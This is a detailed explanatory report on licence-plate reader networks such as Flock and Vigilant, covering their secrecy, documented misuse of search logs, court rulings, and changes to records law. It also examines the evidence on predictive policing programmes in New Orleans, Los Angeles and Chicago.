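Police can hide a cell-site simulator in a van, but drivers can see a licence-plate reader on its pole beside the road. Most of the secrecy around plate readers concerns who searches the database behind the cameras, and why. Suppliers and local police have imposed most of that secrecy, whereas the secrecy around simulators came largely from the FBI.

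### From plates to location histories

A reader photographs passing cars, and software converts each plate into text that police can search. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, sells the best-known system. *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) describes it to a federal appeals court on behalf of two drivers who are suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras. The brief gives one side's account but relies largely on testimony and documents from the city and the company. Flock's cameras capture about 97 per cent of passing cars. The software also records a car's make, type and colour, and features such as roof racks and bumper stickers, so police can find a car even when the camera has misread its plate.

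The system can alert police when a camera sees a plate on a list of stolen or wanted cars. An officer can also type in a plate and see everywhere the cameras recorded it during the retention period, which in Norfolk was 30 days and is now 21. These searches cover people whom nobody suspected when the cameras recorded them.

One sighting reveals little, but Norfolk's cameras recorded one of the plaintiffs, a Navy veteran named Lee Schmidt, at least 475 times between 19 February and 2 July, or three to four times a day. Flock's software can plot a car's sightings on a map, suggest its likely route, and find other cars that repeatedly appear in the same places at about the same time. In one state case, a Norfolk officer testified that he had used the data to disprove a suspect's account of his route.

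A town with 20 cameras loses track of a car at the town boundary, but if it shares data with its neighbours it can follow the car into the next town and beyond. Each new camera adds to what every member can search, which gives the supplier with the largest network an advantage over its rivals and gives members a reason to stay. Flock advertises 20 billion data points a month from its customers, and told Norfolk that signing a contract was the only way to reach data from its private customers, such as businesses and homeowners' associations. Norfolk police can search 43 cameras in the city besides their own, and Flock arranged access to those at Home Depot and Lowe's stores. The police also share their data with hundreds of other agencies. A city council that approves a set of cameras is therefore also deciding, often without knowing it, how much police elsewhere can find out about its residents.

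### Vigilant's ban on publicity

Vigilant Solutions, a Californian company founded in 2009, built a national network before Flock existed. By 2014 it held nearly 2 billion plate records, according to Techdirt's *Company Uses Bogus Polls And Gag Orders To Protect Image*. Many came from a sister company, Digital Recognition Network, whose cameras were mounted on repossession agents' cars. Police could therefore search for sightings in places where no police camera had been.

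Under Vigilant's 2014 terms, police needed the company's written consent to publish anything that mentioned the database or the contract. The company said the purpose was to stop customers "cooperating with any media outlet" in ways that would publicise the database. Vigilant could immediately cut off access for any police force that broke the rule.

Vigilant rewrote the clause after it became public. Techdirt considered the new version slightly milder, while the ACLU of Texas thought it even stricter. The later user agreement, which EFF reproduced, gives some support to both views. It no longer gave avoiding attention as the aim, but it now barred customers from using Vigilant's materials in any "disparaging" way and from volunteering any information to the media, including in interviews, without the company's consent.

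The FBI's agreements on cell-site simulators restricted what police could tell a judge, and the bureau defended them as a way to keep criminals from evading capture. Vigilant's clause covered publicity and did not mention courts, and the word "voluntarily" left police free to answer a subpoena or a records request. Vigilant had a commercial reason to avoid attention, since public alarm could lead to laws against its product. By 2015 it had sued or lobbied in at least 22 states on behalf of its technology. It sued Utah, arguing that the First Amendment protected its right to photograph plates, although its own contract limited what police could say about the photographs.

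A police force that broke Vigilant's nondisclosure clause risked only its subscription, so the clause was weaker than the FBI's. It still made it hard for the public to find out which agencies used the database or what they paid.

The Verge reported in January 2018 that ICE had gained access to Vigilant's records through a contract with a Thomson Reuters subsidiary, and that agents could look up five years of a car's sightings. The ACLU of Northern California sued for documents and published them in March 2019. They showed that more than 9,000 ICE officers had access and could search scans shared by more than 80 local police agencies, as well as billions of commercial records. In emails among the documents, an ICE officer asked a detective in La Habra, California, to run plates for him. Such requests bypass sharing agreements, so a city that has refused to share its data with ICE may still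 be supplying it.

Other lawsuits and records requests showed how many plates police were scanning. Los Angeles police and the county sheriff were together scanning about 3 million a week when the ACLU of Southern California and EFF sued for one week of the data. The two agencies argued that records law exempted every scan because each was part of an investigation. In 2017 the California Supreme Court rejected that argument, but told a lower court to consider whether releasing the data would invade drivers' privacy. EFF later used reports released by police to measure how widely they shared scans and how often a scan matched a car under suspicion. With MuckRock, it collected figures from 173 agencies, which had scanned 2.5 billion plates in 2016 and 2017. About 99.5 per cent belonged to cars under no suspicion at the time.

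Private landowners also supplied data to the network. The Irvine Company, a Californian property developer, was passing plate data from its shopping centres to Vigilant. It initially declined to answer EFF's questions. After EFF's report, it told the press that it collected plates at only three malls and that Vigilant gave the data only to three local police departments.

### How Flock spread

Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019, when Flock was renting cameras to towns and neighbourhoods. Norfolk pays $2,500 a year for each camera, so an agency can start with a small budget and add cameras later.

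In 2022 a Norfolk police executive decided to rent 20 cameras. Flock calculated how many the department would need for the coverage it wanted and pointed out grants that could pay for them. By January 2023 the department had signed a five-year agreement for 172 cameras, at about $430,000 a year. According to Soyfer and Frommer, the police chief first spoke about the cameras at a council briefing that May. He told the council that drivers could hardly go any distance "without running into a camera somewhere".

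The department had no policy on using the cameras when it installed them. Months later it issued a temporary order that required patrol officers to stay logged in to Flock for their entire shift and told them to use it "for law enforcement purposes only". Officers had no other guidance on permitted uses for almost two years, until a new Virginia law forced the department to write a fuller policy.

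Residents of many other towns complain that their councils hardly discussed Flock before signing, according to 404 Media's *‘DO NOT MENTION ALPR USAGE’*. The company now counts more than 5,000 communities as users. Investors valued it at $8.4 billion in April 2026, according to Primack's *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (2026).

Flock offers to write what police say about it, whereas Vigilant tried to stop them from talking. In March 2026 a resident asked the police at the College of William & Mary in Virginia how they shared their Flock data. The police chief, Don Butler, passed the question to the company because he wanted to be transparent and to get the answer right. *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* (Falayi, 2026) reports that a Flock vice president replied with scripted questions and answers and told Butler he could forward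 the email as it was. The script did not directly answer the resident's question. A university spokesman defended such exchanges as a normal use of the company's expertise.

### What the search logs revealed

Flock asks officers to enter a reason for each search and keeps a log. A police force can download the log of its own officers' searches and the log of other agencies' searches of its cameras. Because many agencies search the whole country at once, one small town's log can contain searches by thousands of outside officers. Anyone can request that log from the town under state records law.

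In May 2025, the news site 404 Media used a log from the police in Danville, Illinois, to find more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal immigration agents or for an apparent immigration purpose. ICE had no contract with Flock at the time and got the data through officers whose agencies did. That August, Illinois's secretary of state announced that Flock had also let US Customs and Border Protection search Illinois cameras. The company admitted running pilot programmes with federal agencies and paused them.

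EFF analysed 12 million police searches by more than 3,900 agencies and reported in November 2025 that over 50 agencies had also run hundreds of searches connected to demonstrations.

In the most notorious search, deputies in Johnson County, Texas, looked for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. They searched 83,000 cameras nationwide, including some in states where abortion is legal. Sheriff Adam King told 404 Media that her family feared she would bleed to death and that his officers wanted to get her to a hospital (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Records published that October cast doubt on this explanation, because deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman. There would have been no explanation to check if the officer had not mentioned an abortion in the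 search log.

Many entries are much less informative. Norfolk's officers had run more than 230,000 searches before anyone in the department first looked at its logs in May 2025. The three most common reasons, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly 75,000 of them. One officer repeatedly entered "protestor identification", and another typed "la la la la". Officers must now give a case number, but a city official testified that nobody checks whether the numbers are real, because checking would take too long. The department knows of two cases of misuse and found neither through an audit.

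Officers have also used the system on people they knew. A police chief in Kansas searched for his former girlfriend 164 times, and in November 2025 Georgia's state investigators arrested another chief for stalking and harassment. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reports that an IT employee at the University of Georgia's police department ran 85 unauthorised searches, some about a hit-and-run involving his wife. In another Georgia county, Tyler Murkerson alleges in a lawsuit that deputies searched for his car for months while he was suing the sheriff over an earlier arrest. *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Murkerson also wants to represent everyone whose car Georgia police searched for without recording an investigative reason.

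A strange log entry does not prove abuse. The sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85, but some of those turned out to belong to homicide and car-theft investigations. The known cases of misuse are a minimum, since departments find them only when they look or when somebody complains. Nobody can estimate the true rate from logs full of vague entries like "inv".

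### Instructions to keep quiet

Some agencies responded to this scrutiny by telling officers to record less detail about their searches. 404 Media reported in 2026 that police in several states had received advice to be "as vague as permissible" about why they were using Flock, since the public could request the logs. The FBI and the Justice Department had passed on the warning. EFF reports that Houston's police gave their officers the same instruction. An officer who follows it complies with the rule to enter a reason but leaves out the information that makes the rule useful.

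Wapello County, Iowa, which has four Flock cameras, went further in a November 2025 policy that a 404 Media reader obtained through a records request. The policy tells officers, in capital letters, not to mention the cameras to the people they stop, and not to mention them in a report or complaint "unless absolutely necessary". If officers have to explain how they found a car, it advises them to write that they used "county resources". It also says they should treat a sighting like intelligence, as a lead that they then verify.

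Sheriff Don Phillips defended the policy by saying that deputies check the plate themselves before acting. He argued that because the stop is based on that check, drivers do not need to know about the camera, and that telling them would help criminals avoid it.

The policy is milder than the FBI's old terms for simulators, because officers must tell the truth if a lawyer asks directly. But a defence lawyer who reads only about "county resources" may never think to ask. Phillips's argument works best for an alert about a stolen car, where the deputy can confirm the theft and the camera adds little. It is much weaker when police have searched weeks of a driver's movements. Judges are now arguing about such searches, and a court cannot learn that one happened from a later check of the plate.

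Border Patrol agents have also used a form of parallel construction to hide plate searches. The Associated Press found that they monitored the driving patterns of millions of Americans and that local police then stopped drivers on minor pretexts.

### Norfolk and the courts

Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued Norfolk in October 2024. They argue that recording every driver's movements without a warrant is an unconstitutional search. The federal government filed a statement supporting the city, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026).

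On 27 January 2026 the court ruled for Norfolk. The judge found "insufficient" evidence that the cameras captured enough images to reconstruct the whole of a driver's movements, according to *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm that represents the plaintiffs. On appeal, its lawyers say the judge applied the wrong test and should have asked whether the surveillance lasts long enough to reveal a person's habits, however many gaps it has. In 2021 the same appeals court ruled against Baltimore's use of aircraft to track people across the city, though the aircraft could not follow everyone all the time.

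Under the district judge's test, a city's cameras are lawful until it installs enough of them to make the whole system a search. Norfolk's police have repeatedly asked for more cameras, and their deputy chief replied that the department would consider them as money became available.

The appeal was still pending in late November 2026, when The Virginian-Pilot drew on it for a report on the reasons officers had logged, including a search for a stolen pet. Crow's Nest's *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026) summarises that report.

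Other judges have reached different conclusions. In October 2026 Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, threw out evidence from a search by a deputy who had looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate. The deputy received a month of location data, including more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill called the cameras "indiscriminate mass surveillance". A Flock spokesman said her ruling went against most similar decisions and that Flock expected a higher court to overturn it.

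The next month Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected her reasoning in the case of a man accused of transporting a minor for sex. He wrote that a reader provides only "a snapshot of the suspect's location", because a driver has to pass a camera before the system records anything. He also declined to speculate about what Flock's technology might do in future.

The Oklahoma and Norfolk judges disagreed about how complete a record must be before it counts as a search. The number of sightings cannot explain the disagreement, since Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt about 107 times in an average 30 days, roughly double the count in Oklahoma. The Supreme Court's ruling in June 2026 that even a couple of hours of phone location data is a search seems to favour the drivers, but a phone reports its location wherever it goes, while a plate reader records a car only at certain points. Lewis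 ruled for the police five months after that decision. A federal appeals court covering Ohio is considering the same question in *United States v. Sturdivant*, and EFF and the ACLU have asked it to require a warrant (Crocker, 2026, *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*).

### Taking plate data out of records law

Legislators in several states have restricted the records requests that exposed many of these searches. Georgia exempts plate data from its open records law and makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly request police plate data for anything other than law enforcement. Maryland exempts all data that plate readers collect. Illinois ended public access to the state police's plate data in 2025, and Oklahoma exempts prosecutors' data from a programme against uninsured drivers. Washington State exempted plate reader data in 2026, a few months after courts there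 ruled that the images were public records. EFF opposed bills in Connecticut and Arizona. The Arizona bill would make improper access to the data a felony, which EFF worries could apply to someone who obtained it through a records request.

The privacy argument for these laws is good. If anyone could request a town's scans, an abusive husband could look up where his wife parks at night, and an employer could learn which staff visit a clinic. EFF, which opposes plate readers altogether, accepts that the police should not release raw scans of other people's cars. Some of these laws also limit what police may do with the data.

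But the public has relied little on raw scans. It learned of the searches for protesters and for the woman in Texas from logs of what officers typed, which agencies can release with the plate numbers blacked out. EFF proposes that drivers get their own records, that agencies publish totals and error rates, and that a judge or agency weigh privacy against the public interest in deciding whether to release anything else.

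How much an exemption withholds depends on its wording. Washington's covers data "collected by" readers, so one could argue that an officer's search log falls outside it. The Connecticut bill also covered information "created through an analysis" of the data, which could include statistics such as the share of scans that matched a wanted car. Under an exemption that broad, a council deciding whether to renew its cameras might have only the police's account of how well they worked.

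### Whether the readers help solve crime

Police and Flock regularly publicise arrests that began with a plate sighting, and there is no reason to doubt most of them. It is harder to establish how many of those cases police would have solved anyway, and whether the cameras prevent crime.

Lum, Hibdon, Cave and colleagues (2011) ran the best-controlled early test, reported in *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots*. They randomly assigned patrols with plate readers to 15 of 30 high-crime areas in two neighbouring Virginia jurisdictions, and crime did not fall measurably in those 15. The test used a few readers on patrol cars, so the result may not apply to a city with 175 fixed cameras.

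Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, studied the use of plate readers to solve crimes rather than deter them. Their results suggested that large deployments could help police close more car theft and robbery cases. One would expect plates to be most useful in these cases, since the car is either the stolen property or the means of escape. Without random assignment, it is hard to separate the effect of the cameras from other changes in police work.

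In a 2024 study written by its own employees, Flock made the far larger claim that its technology helped solve about 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States. One of the academics who had overseen the study later told 404 Media that police records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis. The figure also counts cases in which police used Flock, whether or not they could have solved them without it.

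Critics make too much of low match rates. California's state auditor found in 2020 that 99.9 per cent of the 320 million images held by Los Angeles police showed cars that were not on a watch list at the time. This shows how much police collect about people they do not suspect, but it does not make the collection useless, because detectives often search after a crime for a car that was not on any list when it drove past.

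Camera errors have also led police to stop innocent drivers. The Institute for Justice has collected dozens of such cases, including some in which police held drivers at gunpoint or jailed them. There is a reasonable case that readers help with car theft and robbery, but little evidence that they reduce crime in general. No study has tested whether a smaller network that kept data for a few days would bring most of the same benefit, though many councils face that choice.

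### Leaving Flock

Between 2021 and 30 August 2026, 214 cities and counties dropped Flock, according to figures from the campaign group Secure Justice in TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Ninety did so in August 2026, about four times as many as in July. Their reasons included cost, police misuse and the sharing of data between agencies.

Flock replied that new city partnerships had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one during 2026, but did not disclose how many it had added. The two sides are probably counting different things. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and early terminations, and dates each one by the vote or announcement, even if the cameras are still up. It recorded 165 departures in the first eight months of 2026. If Flock had counted all of these, it would have added about 1,650 cities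 in the same period, a third of all the communities it claims to serve. Flock may be counting only the contracts that expired.

Other tallies are lower. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) reports that the ACLU counted more than 55 localities in the year to July. DeFlock, a volunteer project that maps the cameras, had listed more than 100 local governments that had paused or ended contracts, according to a Wired item that Crow's Nest linked in November. Even the highest count is small compared with 5,000 communities, but Flock has cut its staff twice. In October it cut 18 per cent through voluntary departures. On 2 December it announced 391 more job losses, 28 per cent of the remaining staff, after growing more slowly than it had expected. Primack links the cuts to a series of controversies that includes police misuse, though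 Flock did not give misuse as a reason. The company promised a new product to prevent abuse of the readers but did not explain how it would work.

Ending a contract does not always remove the cameras. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract with Flock in August 2025 after the state found that federal border agents had been searching Illinois data. Flock, which disputed the city's right to leave early, took down most of the cameras and then put them back without permission. The city sent a legal demand for their removal and covered them with plastic in the meantime. Lincoln Park, a suburb of Detroit, put black bags over its cameras in October 2026 while its council considered what to do.

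In 2016 San Diego's council approved thousands of streetlights with sensors to study traffic and save energy. The lights also contained cameras, which police began to use in 2018, and many council members learned of this only later. When the mayor ordered the cameras off in 2020, the city reportedly could not cut their power without turning off the lights. The affair led to the city's surveillance ordinance. In 2023 the council nevertheless approved a new network of about 500 streetlight cameras with Flock's plate readers, this time knowing what it was voting on. It also had the power to reverse that decision. *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), published by the campaign site DeFlock The USA, reports that the council voted unanimously in November 2026 to shut the readers off.

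Some places are changing suppliers but still using plate readers, much as police switched suppliers when Harris stopped selling them cell-site simulators. Tempe tried out readers from Axon, a rival of Flock. Los Angeles police dropped Flock in July 2026, but they had collected plate data with other companies' equipment for years before using Flock's. Changing suppliers can address complaints about Flock's sharing with federal agents, but police will still have a long record of where people drive unless the council also shortens the time they may keep it.

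Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, argues that each departure makes the network less valuable to the agencies that stay, because their searches cover fewer places. A city that leaves also stops its own cameras from feeding searches in other states. But its neighbours can still record its residents, who may pass a Flock camera as soon as they cross the city limits.

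## Predictive policing in New Orleans, Los Angeles and Chicago

Predictive policing software mostly analyses records that police already hold, and scores places or people by their estimated risk of future crime. A department can adopt it without installing cameras, so residents see no sign of it. Police in New Orleans used such software for six years without the knowledge of leading council members. Los Angeles and Chicago used theirs more openly, but for years neither city had good evidence that it reduced crime.

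### Forecasting places and scoring people

Place-based software uses the times and locations of past crimes to predict where the next ones will happen. PredPol, the best-known product, is based on mathematics from the study of earthquakes. Just as a tremor makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while, a car theft raises the software's estimate of the chance of another theft in the same few streets, and the estimate falls if none follows. For each shift, the software draws small boxes on a map, and officers drive to them between calls.

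Person-based systems score individuals, using records such as their arrests, the shootings in which they were victims, and their associates. These systems draw heavily on research by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who found that a small share of a city's residents accounts for much of its gun violence, and that the people most at risk of being shot closely resemble those most likely to shoot. Papachristos rejects using his work for heavy-handed enforcement and wants cities to treat people at risk as victims, according to The Lens' *Months after end of 'predictive policing' contract* (2018).

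Both kinds of system can mistake police activity for crime. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but police send 20 patrols a week to the first and 10 to the second, and each patrol makes one arrest. The records show twice as much drug crime in the first neighbourhood. If software shares out the next week's patrols in proportion to those records, it sends 20 and 10 again, and the new arrests seem to confirm the forecast. If it instead sends 25 patrols to the area with the higher count and 5 to the other, the gap in that week's arrests grows to five to one, even though the amount of dealing has not changed.

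In 2016 the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a reconstruction of PredPol's algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. According to *Minority Report*, a 2018 article on Harvard Law School's journals site, it would have sent police to Black neighbourhoods at twice the rate of white ones, although health surveys suggest that illegal drug use is about equal across racial groups. The distortion is smaller for crimes that victims report themselves, such as car theft, because the owner usually calls the police whether or not a patrol was nearby. Los Angeles used PredPol only for car theft and thefts from cars.

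### Palantir's free software in New Orleans

Palantir Technologies, a data-analysis company that started with money from the CIA's venture-capital arm, came to New Orleans through James Carville, the strategist behind Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign. Carville called the project "entirely my idea" and said he acted because he was concerned about young people shooting each other. Accounts differ on whether he was already working for the company. Ali Winston's 2018 investigation for The Verge reports that Palantir was paying him by 2011. *Controversial Policing Software Draws Criticism in New Orleans*, an article from the Baton Rouge newspaper The Advocate that ran in Government Technology, reports that he became a consultant after Palantir came to the city.

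On 23 February 2012 Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed an agreement that gave New Orleans free use of Palantir's software as part of NOLA for Life, his programme to reduce murders. Licences and support for the company's police software can cost millions of dollars a year, but Palantir donated them, so the city held no public purchasing process. Landrieu's office later said the agreement had not needed the council's approval because no money changed hands. The council had no power to approve police contracts in any case, but a payment would probably have appeared in a budget, where members could have asked about it.

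In return, New Orleans let Palantir use the city's criminal and non-criminal records to train its forecasting software and, from January 2013, use the police's account for a commercial database of addresses, court filings and other public records. Palantir's sales staff also cited "proven outcomes" in New Orleans when they approached Chicago's police in late 2013 and proposed a package priced at about $3 million. Chicago did not buy it. The New Orleans agreement initially ran for two years, and the city extended it three times, the last time until 21 February 2018.

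An analyst could type in a nickname, a partial number plate or a phone number, and the software would show links to people, cars, weapons and addresses. It drew on police reports, jail phone calls and field interview cards, which officers fill in after meeting someone, even if they make no arrest. Officers completed more than 70,000 cards in 2011 and 2012, when the police chief was measuring their performance by the number of cards. The software could therefore link a person to a gang member because police had stopped the two of them together.

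Jeff Asher, a former CIA analyst hired by the New Orleans police in 2013, traced the connections of everyone shot in the city from 2011 to 2013. He used them to list about 3,900 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence, roughly one per cent of the population. City officials said they had used the software to help choose people for "call-ins", meetings where officials offered help with work and training and warned attendees that they would be prosecuted harshly if they reoffended.

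The city delivered much more punishment than help. Of 308 people who attended call-ins between October 2012 and March 2017, seven completed vocational training and nine completed paid work experience, while police detained 50 after their meeting. In the 16 months to March 2014, prosecutors indicted 83 alleged gang members. Murders fell at first, but not for long, and an evaluation found no statistically significant decline in the Central City neighbourhoods the programme targeted.

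Police and city officials disputed much of this account in The Advocate. They said the software mainly saved analysts from searching 16 separate databases, they had not used it to search social media, and little had come of the risk list. Asher said he had meant the list to guide social services. However, The Lens reported that he had co-written a presentation describing Palantir as an "integral part of the investigative process". Both descriptions could be true if detectives relied on the software for searches and seldom looked at the list.

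No known agreement required New Orleans to hide the software the way the FBI had required Baltimore to hide its simulators. Palantir mentioned its work in the city in an annual report on its philanthropy, without saying that the work included forecasts about individuals. But Jason Williams, the council's president, and Susan Guidry, who chaired its criminal justice committee, had never heard of the arrangement. Two University of Cincinnati professors who had helped design the police's gang database and had evaluated the anti-violence strategy did not know that the software was using the database.

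Defence lawyers did not know about the police's partnership with Palantir either. In one case, federal prosecutors accused Evans Lewis of belonging to the 39ers gang and taking part in a drug ring and several murders. They handed over more than 60,000 pages of evidence, which did not mention the partnership, a source familiar with the trial told The Verge. Ronal Serpas, the police chief when the partnership began, had named the software as one of the tools for identifying members of such gangs. But people familiar with the investigations said detectives had laid the groundwork before Asher arrived. If so, prosecutors may have had nothing to disclose, but Lewis's lawyers could not check this because they did not know about the partnership.

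Winston's article appeared on 27 February 2018. Two weeks later Landrieu's office said it would not renew the agreement, which had lapsed a few days before publication. The publicity clearly made renewal harder, but the police were probably already using the software less. The last analyst who worked with it had left in January, and the police had not replaced him. They said they could reproduce some of its functions without it.

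When the article appeared, Kentrell Hickerson was already seeking a new trial after his conviction two years earlier for racketeering and drug conspiracy. His lawyer then added the argument that the defence should have received any report the software had produced on the 3NG gang that did not name Hickerson. The lawyer told The Verge that a prosecutor admitted at a hearing in March to using the system himself, according to Type Investigations. But the prosecutor told the judge that the 3NG case had begun with a detective hiding in an abandoned house to photograph drug dealers, and his office insisted that Palantir had played no part in the case (Government Technology's *New Orleans' Secretive Crime Software Opens Door for Conviction Challenge*). The judge later allowed subpoenas for records about the software.

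In May 2016, according to emails that reporters obtained, Zach Donnini, an analyst for the New Orleans police, told Palantir that he had built a "gang-member scorecard" in Excel and asked whether the company could help him rank individuals by risk. Courtney Bowman, a privacy engineer at Palantir, replied with "serious concerns" and warned that an opaque score would give a false impression of certainty. The city later refused to release the spreadsheet, citing the records-law exemption for investigative techniques, so it could keep the riskier tool secret without a vendor's help.

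Landrieu's successor, LaToya Cantrell, kept a promise not to bring Palantir back. But by August 2018 her advisers were planning a new list of about 2,000 high-risk people, whom they wanted to offer social services instead of prosecution. Asher had a leading role, and Papachristos was the list's designer. Papachristos suggested explaining the plan at public meetings, so as not to "repeat Palantir", but one adviser thought that would be a "painful process" and another doubted they had the capacity. The Lens learned of the plan from documents it obtained.

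### PredPol and LASER in Los Angeles

Los Angeles police began using PredPol in 2011 and eventually made it available across the city. In September 2011 they also started LASER (Los Angeles' Strategic Extraction and Restoration) in Newton, an area with more than 40 active gangs. The Justice Department funded LASER with two grants totalling about $900,000. Its designers compared removing violent offenders to removing a tumour with laser surgery.

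LASER targeted both places and people. Analysts used maps of gun crime to choose zones for extra patrols, and they scored people using arrest reports and interview cards. A person received five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a handgun arrest, and a violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the past two years added one point, but the written rules never defined the term. The 12 people with the most points in each area were labeled "chronic offenders". Officers received a bulletin with each person's photograph, address and car, and a warning that being listed did not justify a stop or an arrest.

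Software did less of this work than the term "predictive policing" suggests. PredPol's algorithm chose its boxes, but in LASER people made the selections and Palantir's platform compiled the records.

In May 2018 a campaign group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, published a critical report and asked for an independent review. That August the civilian commission that oversees the police ordered one from its inspector general. The resulting *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that the points system often did not determine who went on the list. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points, and two of the eight police areas that the inspectors visited ignored the points altogether. Among the 255 people with a detailed score, 44 per cent had at most one arrest for violent crime. Some areas had listed people with only property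 offences.

The review also found that the lists had less effect on most people than critics feared. Nearly 30 per cent of those in the database had no recorded follow-up. When officers tried to visit someone, they failed to find them about 70 per cent of the time. The inspectors identified only one complaint and one use of force that seemed to arise from the programme. The programme's racial make-up roughly matched that of people arrested for serious violent crime, although arrests partly reflect where police patrol.

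The programme's research partner, Justice & Security Strategies, credited LASER with cutting homicides in Newton from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. That fall is large but covers only one area over one year. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5 per cent inside the zones and 4 per cent outside them, which is too small a difference to credit to the programme. Police could not be sure how long they had spent in the zones, because three zones contained police buildings and the tracking system counted hours when patrol cars were parked there. Those hours made up as much as a third of the 2018 total.

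PredPol's records had the same problem. In January 2019 officers made 24,247 recorded visits to its boxes, and 74 per cent of the visits lasted less than a minute. The most visited box contained a police building. Two tracking systems gave incompatible figures for the same work. In the Devonshire area, one recorded 3,877 hours in a year and the other 901. Eight years after the police started using PredPol, the inspector general concluded that the data could not show whether it reduced crime.

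The Los Angeles Police Department stopped issuing its chronic-offender lists in August 2018, but the public did not learn of this until March 2019. The following month Chief Michel Moore ended the rest of LASER, a day after commissioners questioned whether it worked. Moore argued that the data programmes had helped bring the lowest crime rates in years and that the algorithms did not use race, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019).

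PredPol lasted another year, until Moore dropped it in April 2020. He said he could not justify projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars during the pandemic, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). The inspector general had found that the company was supplying the software free in 2019, so the police would probably have had to start paying for it.

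### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago police began scoring people in 2012. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models, and federal grants of $3.8 million paid for them. The police called the list of scores the Strategic Subject List, which the press called the "heat list".

The first version used only two facts about a person: how many people they had been arrested with who later became homicide victims, and how many such victims they were linked to indirectly, through someone else they had been arrested with. Only links from the past five years counted, and more recent ones counted for more. On 26 March 2013 the police put 426 people on the list and told district commanders to act on it, without specifying how.

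Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), of the policy institute RAND, evaluated this pilot in *Predictions put into practice*. They could not run a proper experiment because the police would not assign people to the list at random. But the police had limited the size of most districts' lists and used their own judgement about names, so some people with similarly high scores had been left off. The researchers used these people for comparison. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and gave the most weight to those who best matched the listed people in age, race, arrests and risk score. After weighting, the comparison group was equivalent to about 273 people. They followed both groups for a year.

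Listed people were no less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed. Homicides across the city fell by nearly four a month after the list began, but the researchers found similar falls when they repeated the calculation as if the list had started in each of several earlier months. The decline had begun before the list, so the list probably did not cause it.

However, listed people were 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting. The estimate is based on only nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Police told the researchers that they searched the list for suspects after a shooting, although the model was designed to estimate who might be killed rather than who might commit a shooting.

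Chicago's list identified few homicide victims, even though the people on it were at far greater risk of being killed than residents without a criminal record, about 0.7 per cent against 0.003 per cent. In the year after the list began, the city had 405 homicides, and three of the victims were among the 426 people listed. Saunders and her colleagues point out that listing people who will not be killed matters little if the police are offering cheap and harmless help, but is a serious problem if the response is intrusive. Most commanders had told their officers simply to make contact, and listed people were about 50 per cent more likely to have a police contact on record.

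When RAND published the study in 2016, the police responded that it described an old model and that they were already using version five. Nobody evaluated versions two to five, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The institute said that 29 per cent of the top 400 people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a great improvement, but the figure comes from the model's developers and counts victims as well as shooters.

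The list also grew to 399,412 people by July 2018, because the police scored everyone arrested in the four years before each calculation. Someone arrested for speeding could have a score, while a shooting victim who had never been arrested did not. An arrest counted even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a jury acquitted the person. A high score could bring a warning visit that exposed the person to tougher charges if they were arrested again.

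Sources disagree about who was on the list. Upturn (2017) analysed data the city had released and counted 127,513 people on the list who had never been arrested or shot. The inspector general's office found that everyone with a score had been arrested. The counts may differ because the released data left out some types of arrest. Upturn also understood that the police recalculated scores every day, but the office found that they had not updated them between August 2016 and January 2019.

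Few officers knew what a score meant. One district commander guessed that 95 per cent of scored people were gang members or associates, but police records listed 16 per cent as confirmed members. Every officer could look up the scores, and from March 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports. Although Chicago's programme was public, senior staff wrongly assured the inspectors that no outside agency had access to the scores. The sheriff's office had received scores under a 2015 agreement, and the police had sent some to prosecutors and the mayor's office.

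### Tests of the forecasts

Police have good reason to be interested in forecasts. Crime clusters in a few streets and among a few people, and many studies have found that extra patrols in high-crime places reduce it. Commanders without software still have to decide where to send officers, and their judgement may be just as biased and harder to check.

The strongest evidence for PredPol comes from trials in Los Angeles and Kent, England. Mohler et al. (2015), which the software's developers co-wrote, found that the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as trained analysts. Patrols that followed the algorithm cut crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while patrols that followed the analysts had no significant effect. A second study of the Los Angeles trial found no significant change in the proportion of arrests that involved minority residents, which is evidence against the fear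 that the forecasts would increase racial bias, at least for burglary and car crime.

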